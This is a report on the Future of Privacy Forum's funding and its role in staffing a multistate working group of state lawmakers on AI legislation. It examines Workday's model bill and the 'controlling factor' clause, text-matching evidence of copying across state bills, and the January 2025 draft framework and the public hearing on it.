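# The Future of Privacy Forum and the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

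## What FPF is, who pays for it and what it did for the working group

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on the law and ethics of personal data and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. From 2023 until 25 February 2025 it convened and staffed the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of state lawmakers, state officials and their aides who hoped to keep their states' AI laws consistent with one another. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the lawmakers assumed it would not do so soon. FPF called itself the group's neutral facilitator. Some critics have argued that industry used the arrangement to weaken the bills, and others that FPF was spreading European-style regulation through state legislatures. Judging either charge requires knowing who funds FPF and what its staff did for the lawmakers.

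### Members and money

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, was previously chief privacy officer at DoubleClick, an advertising company that Google later bought, and then at AOL. FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the organization "membership-focused" and puts its membership at more than 220 organizations. Tatiana Rice's 2024 slides for the National Conference of State Legislatures, *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, list more than 220 member companies and 5 foundations, along with more than 55 academics and more than 20 advocates and civil society members. Rice was then FPF's deputy director for U.S. legislation.

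According to FPF's page *Member Levels Benefits*, a company's seat on the advisory board cost $35,000 as of August 2026, and the top membership level cost $100,000 or more. Dues may have been different while the working group was active. Companies at the top level also receive strategic guidance on public policy from FPF's leaders. Members at both levels receive tracking and analysis of state and federal privacy bills. FPF was already selling this service when the working group started. Its brochure *FPF Membership* (2023) offered companies analysis "to help you understand what the regulators are considering".

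FPF's lists identify some of the companies around it, though being listed does not always mean that a company paid FPF. The directory of its *2023 Advisory Board Annual Meeting* (2023) includes staff of Amazon, Wells Fargo, Roblox and American Honda under a heading that mixes board members with guests. In February 2024 FPF updated a guide to good practice for AI in hiring, which it had written with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday. FPF also opened a Center for AI that year. The center's leadership council included employees of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Workday, along with academics and regulators. Its one sitting state legislator was James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who chaired the working group's steering committee. His seat does not prove influence in either direction, but it put him on an FPF advisory body with people from companies that his bills would regulate.

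FPF's main legal entity, the FPF Education and Innovation Foundation, files a yearly tax return called Form 990, as most American charities do. The totals come from those returns, as listed in ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* for the years to 2023 and in the charity database Impala's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation* for 2024.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
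| 2021 | $9.8 million | $9.1 million |
| 2022 | $10.8 million | $12.4 million |
| 2023 | $9.1 million | $13.2 million |
| 2024 | $9.9 million | $14.4 million (operating budget) |

A sister organization adds little to this. It took in $154,566 in 2024 and ended the year with no net assets, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Privacy Forum*. The main entity spent more than it earned in both 2022 and 2023, and its net assets fell from $7.0 million at the end of 2021 to $1.4 million at the end of 2023, so it had little in reserve if members left.

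The share of revenue that comes from companies is harder to determine, because ProPublica's figures group nearly all revenue (91.7% in 2023) under contributions. Polonetsky wrote on 25 February 2025 that "over 90%" of FPF's funding came from the private sector, in a statement that now appears below an earlier press release by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). That share must include private foundations. Granted AI's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* lists two large foundation grants for 2024: $1 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan) and $475,000 from the Gates Foundation. Together they equal about 15% of that year's revenue. Government grants made up less than 5%, according to Impala. This leaves roughly four fifths for companies and smaller sources, though the estimate is imprecise because a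 grant does not always count as income in the year the funder pays it.

Polonetsky of FPF wrote that the organization had neither sought nor received grant support for the working group. If so, FPF paid for the group from its general budget, most of which comes from companies.

### How the working group began

The idea came out of earlier state lawmaking on data privacy. Maroney, a Democrat, was one of the architects of Connecticut's 2022 privacy law. While working on it, he began comparing notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator who was sponsoring a similar bill in Colorado. According to IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), a report by an association of privacy professionals, Maroney concluded from those talks that legislators in different states tend not to know what the others are doing, and that they can usefully trade tactics for passing a bill as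 well as its text. He also thought the states had started too late on privacy.

FPF's member companies had an interest in the group aligning the state bills, whatever they thought of any particular duty in them. A business that operates in thirty states would rather comply with one definition of a high-risk system than with thirty. Maroney said that lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" from the technology industry that it disliked a patchwork of state laws, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

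Maroney told Pluribus News of his plan in May 2023. That August, at the summit of the National Conference of State Legislatures in Indianapolis, lawmakers announced a task force to write AI legislation with unified language. Its members came from states including Colorado, California, Texas, Florida and Minnesota, and Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023) named Maroney a leader of the effort. The working group first met on 14 September 2023. According to Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states*, more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states were taking part that fall. The first session was an overview of AI, generative AI and their uses, and Maroney planned to hold at least four or five more by video, every other week.

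By late 2023 he was counting about 100 lawmakers and staff, and in October 2024 FPF announced that the group had more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. The group grew fast, but the counts are not directly comparable because some include legislative aides and others do not.

It is less clear when FPF became involved, because several early reports name only Maroney. Axios did not mention FPF in August, and neither did Pluribus News in early October, when *Absent federal action, states consider AI laws* described him as the group's leader. The earliest dated report that connects FPF with the group is Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023), which describes Maroney as helping to lead an effort "through the Future of Privacy Forum". It was published on 3 October, nineteen days after the first meeting. FPF was involved by then and may well have been from the first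 day, since Pluribus News left it out even after Axios had reported its role.

FPF later wrote that it "volunteered" to assist and convene the group, and also that it "brought together" the lawmakers. The first description fits the 2023 reports better, because the plan was Maroney's and FPF supplied the means to carry it out.

### Who did what

FPF described the division of labour on a web page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, which it launched on 21 October 2024, thirteen months after the first meeting. Any state legislator or public official could join, and so could their current staff. A steering committee chose the topics and the agenda. FPF provided what it called an administrative platform and helped the committee find and schedule speakers from industry, universities, civil society and regulators.

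Meetings alternated between open and closed sessions. In the open sessions, outside experts gave presentations and joined roundtable discussions. The closed sessions were for lawmakers and their staff, who could talk frankly about approaches and difficulties. Besides AI itself, the meetings covered data privacy, enforcement, workforce training and intimate images shared without consent.

Rice was FPF's contact for the group. Lawmakers who wanted to join and experts who wanted to present wrote to her. FPF then reviewed the experts' material and passed it to the steering committee "as appropriate". The committee made the final decision on speakers, but FPF had some influence over which unsolicited offers reached it. That influence was modest and ordinary for a secretariat, but it was where FPF most clearly exercised its own judgment in the procedure.

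Two rules were meant to keep the group apart from FPF's paying members. The first was the Chatham House Rule, which FPF took to mean that participants would not share details of a conversation outside the session, "including with other FPF staff". The second barred the group from dealing with FPF members unless the steering committee invited one as an expert. The word "other" implies that at least one FPF employee took part in sessions, but it is unclear from FPF's description whether that included the closed ones.

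Rice's other work for FPF concerned the same legislation. She sent the Connecticut legislature comments on Maroney's AI bill in February 2024. In *Setting the Stage*, an FPF commentary on the bill, she called it "groundbreaking" and said she looked forward to refining the framework with him and other policymakers. In October 2024 she told Fox News that "the kind of companies that we work with" were frustrated by the slow pace of Congress. None of this breaks either rule, but the rules could not keep what Rice learned from the lawmakers separate from what she knew as one of FPF's leading analysts of state bills, and were not presented as doing so.

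The steering committee had eleven members:

- James Maroney, Connecticut senator (Democrat), chair
- Kristin Bahner, Minnesota representative (Democrat)
- Giovanni Capriglione, Texas representative (Republican)
- Steve Elkins, Minnesota representative (Democrat)
- Kristen Gonzalez, New York senator (Democrat)
- Katie Fry Hester, Maryland senator (Democrat)
- Shelley Hughes, Alaska senator (Republican)
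- Maureen Mahoney, deputy director of policy and legislation at the California Privacy Protection Agency
- Michelle Maldonado, Virginia delegate (Democrat)
- Fiona McFarland, Florida representative (Republican)
- Robert Rodriguez, Colorado senator (Democrat)

That makes seven Democrats, three Republicans and one agency official. FPF did not publish the names of the other members. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, complained in an April 2025 letter to Polonetsky that FPF had refused to provide them. Some had come forward in December 2024, when lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter calling for state AI laws. Outsiders could not check who else attended or how those others split between the parties.

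Accounts of the group's purpose also differ. In October 2023 Axios reported that the members were meeting to produce a bill template, with common definitions and broad limits on AI, as a starting point for every state. A year later FPF wrote that the group's main aim was shared understanding and that it did not seek to advance particular proposals, although individual lawmakers might release model legislation on their own initiative. By FPF's account, a draft by steering committee members was their own work, and neither the group nor FPF endorsed it.

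### The kind of bill at issue

Maroney's 2024 bill, Senate Bill 2, shows why the distinction mattered. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that he had written it with help from the working group. The bill failed in Connecticut but became the model for the law Colorado enacted in May 2024, the first comprehensive state law on AI.

Bills of this type impose duties only for AI systems that help make a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to something important, such as a job, a loan, housing or health care. Most uses of AI are not covered. An employer that receives two thousand applications for a job, for example, might buy software that scores each applicant. Rice's slides, which previewed FPF's 2024 report on state AI bills, list the duties that these bills commonly impose on such systems'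 use.

The developer, the company that built the software, has to tell the employer the tool's purpose and limits, how it built and tested the tool, and what it did to reduce the risks. It may also have to publish information about the systems it offers.

The employer is the deployer. It has to write an impact assessment, a review of the tool's purpose, its safeguards and the harm it might do to applicants. Many bills also require it to run a governance program, a standing set of policies and controls for its use of AI. It has to tell applicants about the software, and it may have to report any discrimination it finds in the tool.

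An applicant learns that software will score the applications, and roughly how. If she is turned down, she may be entitled to an explanation. She may also be able to correct wrong data, such as a gap in employment that never happened, and have a person review the result. Some bills let people opt out beforehand. Few applicants would get all of these rights, because the bills include different ones.

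Most of these duties stem from a concern about algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. It can be unintentional. For example, hiring software that marks down long breaks in employment may reject women more often than men even if it never sees an applicant's sex. The 2024 text of Connecticut's bill, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, went further and covered any system that "materially increases the risk" of unjustified differential treatment or impact.

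States disagreed about what the law should require of a company when this happens. Colorado required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from risks of discrimination that they know of or could reasonably foresee. A California bill, AB 2930, would have prohibited deployers from using a tool that results in discrimination. An employer that tested its software carefully and still got a skewed result would have a defence under Colorado's rule but probably not under California's.

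They also disagreed about how large a part the software must play before the law applies. If the employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, the score controls the decision. If a recruiter gives the score real weight but also reads the applications, it is a substantial factor. If a tool only sorts the files for the recruiter, it facilitates the decision. A law that covers all three cases reaches far more employers than one that covers only the first. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in 2023 that the definitions in AB 331, an earlier California bill, were so broad that they could cover spreadsheets. Axios noted that California's privacy agency and the sponsor of AB 331 seemed to be proposing different standards for the software's role.

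## Workday's model bill and the question of industry influence

The software's role in a decision is also where a company's influence on the state bills is easiest to trace. The evidence comes mainly from The Record's March 2024 investigation, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants. It had written a model bill, a template that legislators in several states can adapt and introduce. The draft was marked confidential, but several lawmakers and their aides had apparently seen it.

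The Record, a news site that covers cybersecurity and privacy, found language closely resembling central parts of the template in bills from six states. Legislators introduced the bills in New York and Washington on 8 January 2024, in Connecticut and Rhode Island on 7 February, in Illinois on 8 February and in California on 15 February. The Connecticut bill was Maroney's Senate Bill 2. He told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered their ideas.

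Other sponsors were open about the company's help. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said he had worked on his bill with Workday and several other technology companies. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced hers with a press release quoting Chandler Morse, a senior Workday lobbyist, as "pleased to have contributed to its development". Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. That is plausible, since legislators often copy from one another, and Shavers had spoken to a California colleague about their bills.

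Workday had a good deal at stake. Its platform handles nearly one in four US job applications, according to *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024), a set of slides for state lawmakers. The slides recommend that states adopt similar laws that focus on consequential decisions, require impact assessments, and give developers and deployers separate duties. Morse told Axios (2024) that Workday had come to see some state lawmakers as a "shadow Congress" on AI.

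### What "controlling factor" leaves out

Critics objected most to the clause limiting Workday's template to tools that a company had "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. The Record found this clause, with very slight changes, in at least six states' bills. An early text of SB 2 from the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) uses "a controlling factor", which is slightly broader because a decision can have more than one controlling factor.

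Suppose the employer with 2,000 applications uses software to rank them. A recruiter glances at the top 50 names and approves them all for interview, and nobody reads the other 1,950 applications. In practice the ranking has rejected those people, but the employer can argue that the recruiter made the decision and the software only helped. The developer can point to marketing that describes the product as an aid to recruiters. If these arguments hold, neither company has any duties under the law.

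A court might well reject them, since a ranking that nobody overrides looks very much like a controlling factor. But the dispute may never reach a court. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group known as CDT, explained in testimony on SB 2 on 29 February that the employer would decide for itself whether the law covered its tool. If it decided that the law did not, it would not have to disclose the tool, and applicants who did not know about the ranking could not challenge that decision.

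CDT cited New York City's law on AI in hiring, which has a similar limit. Researchers at Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found that few companies carried out the audits or made the disclosures the law requires. This fits CDT's prediction, although some of the others may simply have been ignoring the law.

The main alternative was "substantial factor", the term in the version of SB 2 that the Connecticut Senate passed on 24 April 2024. Under the definition in a Future of Privacy Forum fact sheet (2024), the software's output must help in making the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome". The ranking in the example clearly meets that test, regardless of the recruiter's approval, because it helped her choose and a different ranking would have put other people on the interview list.

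A drawback of the wider test is that it also covers careful employers. A recruiter might read all forty applications for a post, check the scores last and disagree with a third of them. Those scores could still change who gets the job, so her employer would have the same duties as the employer that approved the list unread. Workday told The Record that the law should distinguish AI that controls a decision from AI that advises "an informed human" who remains accountable for it. The distinction is reasonable, but the clause did not require an employer to show that its recruiter was informed or had actually made the decision.

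Connecticut dropped Workday's term, "controlling factor", late in the process. The state's main business association, CBIA, still used it to describe the bill on 19 April in *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024). Five days later, the Senate passed a version that used "substantial factor" instead. This came close to CDT's request to cover any system that "makes, or assists in making," a decision, but added a condition. Maroney kept "substantial factor" in his 2025 bill. Colorado's replacement AI law, signed in May 2026, uses a different test and applies to tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

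### Audits, notice and lawsuits

The clause worried critics more because the template did not require independent audits. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told The Record that the clause and the lack of required audits together made it much harder to challenge a company that said its system was exempt. The template relied on impact assessments, which a company could carry out on its own product. CDT testified that some vendors had already published misleading ones, either by choosing favourable data or by giving a hired reviewer only partial access. It wanted assessors with no role in building, selling or using the tool and no financial interest in a company that did. It also pointed out that SB 2 would not require a company to fix a risk of discrimination it had found.

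Workday called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's bill put the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance. Critics doubted that such offices had the staff or expertise. Workday's argument was weaker still for Connecticut and Colorado. In *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*, Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) reported for the Associated Press that companies there would not routinely have sent their assessments to the government. Companies would have had to tell the attorney general if they found discrimination, but they would have done the checking themselves.

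The template also gave workers no private right of action, which would let harmed individuals sue rather than rely on the state for enforcement. "Most people expect that if they're discriminated against in employment that they can sue," said Cody Venzke of the ACLU. Workday endorsed California's bill after that right was removed. According to Bedayn and colleagues, the company argued that private suits would leave decisions to judges, many of whom are not technology experts, and could produce inconsistent rules.

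People could already sue under existing discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing Workday when The Record published its article. He says that more than 100 job applications he made through the company's software were rejected. Workday says the case has no merit. But applicants need to know that software was involved before they can bring such a case, which is why Matt Scherer of CDT called the gaps in the notice rules "the overarching No. 1 problem with all of these bills".

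Maroney rejected the charge that he and Capriglione, the Texas representative on the steering committee, were promoting "industry-written bills". At a press conference in April 2024, he said that industry was spending heavily to defeat the legislation and that the Consumer Technology Association had bought advertisements and built a website against it. He added that he had worked with academics and civil society. The opposition was real, but it does not settle whether industry shaped the bills, because a company that sells hiring software may want a law it can accept while other companies would prefer none.

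Scherer gave a less flattering account of the drafting in the Center for Democracy & Technology's podcast *Tech Talk* (2024), recorded after Colorado's legislature had passed its bill. He said the Connecticut bill had a lot of input from industry and hardly any from consumer or labour groups. Colorado's bill derived from it but "improved a lot", he said, because its sponsors took criticism seriously. "It's not a bad bill," he said, though he found loopholes in it. On this account, industry had its greatest influence on the first drafts, and public hearings and amendments later reduced it, which matches what happened to the threshold in Connecticut.

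### How far the text spread

The ACLU and Brown University later tested the copying claim on a much larger set of bills. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They split each bill into sentences and compared every sentence of at least ten words with those in three model bills. They scored similarity by how much text would have to be inserted or deleted to turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more against it.

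Besides Workday's template, they tested one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative association of state legislators.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Nine of 1,804 bills is a tiny share, but most of the others dealt with different subjects, such as deepfakes or task forces. The study placed 319 bills in its group for consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. Even if all nine belong there, they make up only about 3% of that group. More bills, twelve, closely resembled the Lawyers' Committee's template, so industry was not alone in using model legislation. However, the Lawyers' Committee had published its text, while Workday's was marked confidential.

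The nine bills came from Illinois (three), California (two), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington. This largely confirms The Record's list, but adds Oklahoma and omits Connecticut, whose SB 2 fell below the threshold. The ACLU, which had criticised Workday's template, had no obvious reason to want that result.

The Connecticut bill's absence from the results does not show that The Record was wrong. Pham and colleagues compared only the latest version of each bill, and SB 2's latest version no longer had the "controlling factor" wording. The February text might have scored higher. A bill can also copy the clause that matters most to a company and still have fewer than ten matching sentences. For bills longer than 5,000 words, the researchers kept only the opening and the passages around their keywords, which may have removed some matches.

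Text matching cannot detect borrowed ideas either. A legislator could have adopted Workday's preference for company-run assessments over independent audits and expressed it in different words. CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a union guide, uses a looser standard and counts "Workday Bills" in at least eleven states, based on a CDT presentation from October 2024. Colorado is one of them, but the guide also lists Colorado's law as an example of pro-worker legislation, which suggests that a bill's origins don't reliably predict what it contains when it passes.

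The comparison also cannot show who copied whom. Three of the similar bills date from 2023, and Pham and colleagues do not know when Workday first shared its template, so either could have drawn on the other. The researchers suggest that press coverage and advocacy in 2024 may have contributed to the drop in 2025. Their data for 2025 stop in April, but the six bills in The Record's article had all appeared by mid-February, so the missing months probably explain only part of the drop.

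### The session of 1 March and FPF's part in it

On 1 March 2024 a second Workday executive presented the company's vision to what The Record called a "multi-state working group" of legislators convened by Maroney. A Workday spokesperson confirmed the presentation. The article does not mention FPF, but the group was almost certainly the one FPF staffed, since Axios had reported five months earlier that Maroney was running his effort through FPF.

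FPF probably handled at least some of the arrangements, since it later described finding and scheduling speakers as part of its role. There is no public evidence that FPF proposed Workday, and the company had little need for an introduction because its executives had already sent Maroney their bill. FPF's rule was that its members could address the group only at the committee's invitation, but it published that rule seven months after the session, so the rule may not have applied at the time.

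FPF and Workday had close ties. They published a joint guide to AI in hiring in 2023, after what Workday called "a yearlong partnership", and worked together on a new edition in 2026. FPF's *2023 Advisory Board Annual Meeting Attendee Directory* (2023) lists Workday's chief privacy officer among members and guests, but it also lists CDT's vice president of policy, so it is poor evidence that FPF favoured one side.

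Companies provide most of FPF's money, and a company briefed the lawmakers. Neither is unusual in itself. Legislators routinely hear from businesses they plan to regulate. It matters more whether Workday's critics got as good a hearing, which the Chatham House Rule made difficult for outsiders to check.

There is much less evidence that FPF steered the bills towards Workday's position. All six bills in The Record's article had been introduced before 1 March, so the presentation cannot explain their wording. In the following weeks, SB 2 moved away from Workday's threshold. FPF then praised the bill as "groundbreaking", which would be odd if it had been working to keep the company's clause.

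The working group could still have spread the clause earlier. It had been meeting since September 2023, and Maroney told Axios that he hoped it would produce "good model legislation that people will take". If it did spread the clause, close copies should have appeared in the states represented on its steering committee. Only three of the nine bills in the ACLU and Brown count came from those states, two from California and one from New York, and California's representative was an agency official who could not introduce bills. This is a rough test, because most of the group's members were never named.

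Maroney said in April 2025 that FPF had been "purely providing administrative support", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). That may fairly describe its work for the group, but it leaves out FPF's own policy work. FPF wrote in its 2024 report on state AI bills that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" as well as helping to convene them. FPF therefore had opportunities to influence the bills outside the meetings, though this does not show that it used them on Workday's behalf.

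Most people who complained about industry influence in 2024 criticized Workday and the bills' sponsors. FPF drew attention later, largely from free-market groups that thought the bills too strict, even though Workday had also endorsed the working group's efforts, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. When one of these later critics challenged Polonetsky in January 2025, he called FPF a "neutral facilitator".

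## The draft framework of January 2025 and the hearing on it

By the time Polonetsky made that claim, FPF had published a long analysis of the kind of bill the lawmakers were writing, and the working group was about to present a draft framework for other states to adapt. The analysis includes advice to lawmakers, and the framework raises the question of whether FPF's staff also helped to write a bill.

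### FPF's report on the state bills

In *U.S. State AI Legislation*, published in September 2024, Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024) of FPF reviewed what they called key bills from 2023 and 2024. Because they chose which bills to include, their report cannot show how common each idea was among the hundreds of AI bills that states considered. They found that at least seven proposals in 2024 used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system", and at least ten used "automated decision tool" or a similar term.

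They described the same risk-based approach as Rice's slides, with separate duties for developers and deployers and rights for the people affected. Many of the bills exempted common tools such as calculators and spam filters. Some exempted companies already subject to another law, or small businesses that used an off-the-shelf system as its developer intended.

On most disputed points, Rice and colleagues set out each side's case in boxes headed "Considerations" and did not choose between them. In the box on the software's role in a decision, for example, they reported that industry objected to a low threshold, civil rights groups objected to a high one, and even "substantial factor", the intended compromise, satisfied neither side. For the civil rights groups' view, they cited the research on weak compliance with New York City's hiring law, which found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted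 audit reports and 13 had posted notices.

Elsewhere in the report, Rice and colleagues gave advice, writing that fitting duties to clearly defined roles was "important for effective AI regulation" and that consistent definitions would be "crucial" for business compliance and individual rights. They told lawmakers to consider whether government and industry had the capacity to oversee a growing audit industry. They also warned that audits lacked standard methods, but gave no similar list of weaknesses for impact assessments. They cited a paper by Workday and the consultancy Access Partnership on the value of both tools. The warning about audits was fair, but a lawmaker who relied on the report would probably have come away with more doubts about outside audits than about companies' reviews of their own products.

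A supplement offered example wording for business duties and individual rights, taken from other people's bills. An aide on a short deadline could have copied much of it into a new bill. Although collecting wording is different from drafting a bill, it made the selected texts much easier to copy than others.

### The open letter

On 12 December 2024, 62 lawmakers set out their plans in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024). They agreed that state AI policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee important systems. These principles were loose enough for Republicans such as Capriglione to sign alongside Democrats. All ten legislators on the steering committee signed except McFarland of Florida. Bauer-Kahan and Shavers, whose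 bills Workday had helped with, also signed.

The signatories planned to release "draft models of legislation" by the beginning of January and to collect comments in online sessions. They added that the steering committee and other members did not necessarily endorse a model written by particular members. The letter's links for further information and feedback led to FPF's website.

Later that month Maroney described the plan in stronger terms, saying that the working group itself would unveil a model bill in early January and hold a public forum on 13 January (Pluribus News, *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority*, 2024). The forum took place two weeks later than planned.

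This is hard to reconcile with FPF's statement that the group did not aim to advance particular proposals. The disclaimer in the letter only partly resolves the conflict, because although no member had to support the model bill, the group would be presenting it to the public and asking for comments. MLex, a regulatory news service, later described the group as "proposing AI legislation across the country".

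### What the framework contained and who wrote it

The framework's text is not readily available, but testimony and related bills show much of what it contained. The hearing's agenda, Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group*, describes a "High-Risk AI" framework "based on legislation drafted by" Maroney and Rodriguez, the sponsors of the Connecticut and Colorado bills. The agenda lists two texts, the framework and the Texas bill, TRAIGA. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) lists three because it counts Connecticut's revised bill separately.

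Abbate (2025), testifying for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, treated Connecticut's bill as a variation on the framework with two additions. One would require developers to give technical documentation to third parties and the attorney general, and the other would require labels on synthetic content. The framework covered high-risk systems, with some exceptions, and defined "consequential decision", "substantial factor" and "algorithmic discrimination".

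The draft framework very probably also contained the main duties of the bills that group members and their colleagues were introducing that month. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, identified eleven such bills in seven states in *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025). They shared a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, impact assessments, and notice to people when AI was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Most left enforcement to the state attorney general, as did Maroney's revised bill, which also relaxed some duties for deployers that used off-the-shelf systems.

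TRAIGA was broader than the framework, adding distributors as a category of company and creating an AI council that could make rules. Maroney and his colleagues compared it with the framework because, as Pluribus News reported, it could become a model for Republican states.

No public source names the person who wrote the framework. The agenda lists who wrote the earlier bills, but not who adapted them for other states. In *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation*, published on 10 January, Polonetsky (2025) wrote that FPF did not press lawmakers to adopt any particular approach, "nor do we draft any bills". No public evidence contradicts him. It is not known whether FPF staff commented on drafts of the framework, which would be different from writing it. Such comments would not be surprising, since Rice had sent the Connecticut legislature comments on the 2024 bill.

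The framework resembles the approach in FPF's report, but this is weak evidence that FPF influenced it. Maroney and Rodriguez had already used some of the same wording. For example, Connecticut's 2024 bill introduced the term "substantial factor", and Colorado adopted it before FPF described it.

Polonetsky hoped that the group's discussions would lead to "more convergent approaches" across the country. The lawmakers shared that aim, but it favored the Connecticut and Colorado model. That was the most widely used text in January 2025, so states were most likely to converge on it. A legislator who wanted a very different law, or none, had less to gain from the discussions.

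### Who spoke at the hearing

The hearing took place online on 27 January 2025, in two two-hour sessions. Unlike the group's ordinary meetings, it was open to the public and streamed live on YouTube. Senator Hester of Maryland was due to open the morning session and Maroney the afternoon one, with John Verdi, FPF's senior vice president for policy, speaking after each of them. Each witness then had five minutes to speak and up to ten minutes for questions.

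The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups that testified itself, wrote two days later that "the vast majority" of those invited were industry representatives who offered ways to weaken the bills. The agenda lists fifteen witnesses:

| Type | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Companies (5) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Workday |
| Trade associations (3) | BSA, SIIA, TechNet |
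| Labour, consumer and digital rights groups (5) | AFL-CIO, CDT, Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports, EPIC |
| Others (2) | Abundance Institute, Duke University |

Companies and their associations therefore had a modest majority, with eight of the fifteen places, or nine counting the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. The five labour, consumer and digital rights groups had a third of the time, a much larger share than Scherer of CDT had described in the drafting of Connecticut's first bill.

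According to the agenda, the chair selected the speakers, including several members of the public chosen by lottery from earlier requests. The agenda does not identify the lottery speakers, so some of the imbalance may reflect who applied. Four of the five companies (all but Palo Alto Networks) had employees on the leadership council of FPF's Center for AI, but any hearing on these bills would probably have included those companies.

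The witness list also overlapped with the people FPF had consulted. Rice and colleagues had thanked six people for reviewing their report. One was Maroney, and four others were on the agenda: Evangelos Razis of Workday and Meghan Pensyl of BSA, who represented business, and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Scherer, who represented its critics. This suggests that FPF drew on a small group of specialists without favouring one side.

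### Definitions and exemptions

Abbate called the framework "thoughtful" but wanted it narrowed. She argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" should cover only "measurable, demonstrable harm". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wanted lawmakers to prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright and to use broad definitions without loopholes. Such a ban would have followed California's AB 2930 rather than Colorado's law, which imposes a duty of reasonable care.

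SIIA also thought that "substantial factor" was too broad. Three days after the hearing, in a letter on a similar bill in New Mexico, SIIA (2025) pointed to Virginia's definition, under which the software's output had to be capable of altering the decision and also be "the principal basis" for it. Virginia's definition would probably exempt the employer of the careful recruiter with forty applications, because her own reading was the main basis for her choice. Colorado's wider definition could cover that employer. An employer that approved the software's top 50 names without reading their applications would probably have duties in both states. A month later, EPIC criticized the Virginia bill for "weak definitions" that would let companies choose not to comply.

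The two sides were also far apart on exemptions. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025) warned of "overbroad exemptions" across the three texts. SIIA's position was less consistent. Abbate told the working group that TRAIGA's exemption for systems under human oversight might create "unforeseen loopholes", but in the New Mexico letter SIIA objected that the bill lacked an exemption for "sufficient human review". SIIA may have wanted a clearer exemption, though "sufficient" is not much easier to apply than "oversight".

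SIIA noted that this exemption, and another for systems that perform a "preparatory task", came from the European Union's AI Act. Abbate also recommended limiting the law to "legal or similarly significant effects". Rice and colleagues traced that phrase to Europe's data protection law and found it in almost all the state proposals. Several state privacy laws already used it. European law therefore influenced the provisions industry wanted in these bills as well as the duties it disliked.

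Abbate argued that the framework defined a consequential decision in education so broadly that cautious schools might avoid software that personalizes learning or helps with teaching. She preferred TRAIGA's narrower wording, which covered enrolment and educational opportunities. She also wanted the framework to make clear that deployers, not developers, had to notify consumers, since a developer often does not know how its customers use a product.

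### Defences and enforcement

An affirmative defence lets a company avoid liability for a violation if it can prove certain facts. According to Rice and colleagues, the Connecticut and Colorado bills gave a developer this defence if it discovered a violation, fixed it within 30 days, provided notice and evidence of the fix, and followed a recognized risk framework. The best-known such framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

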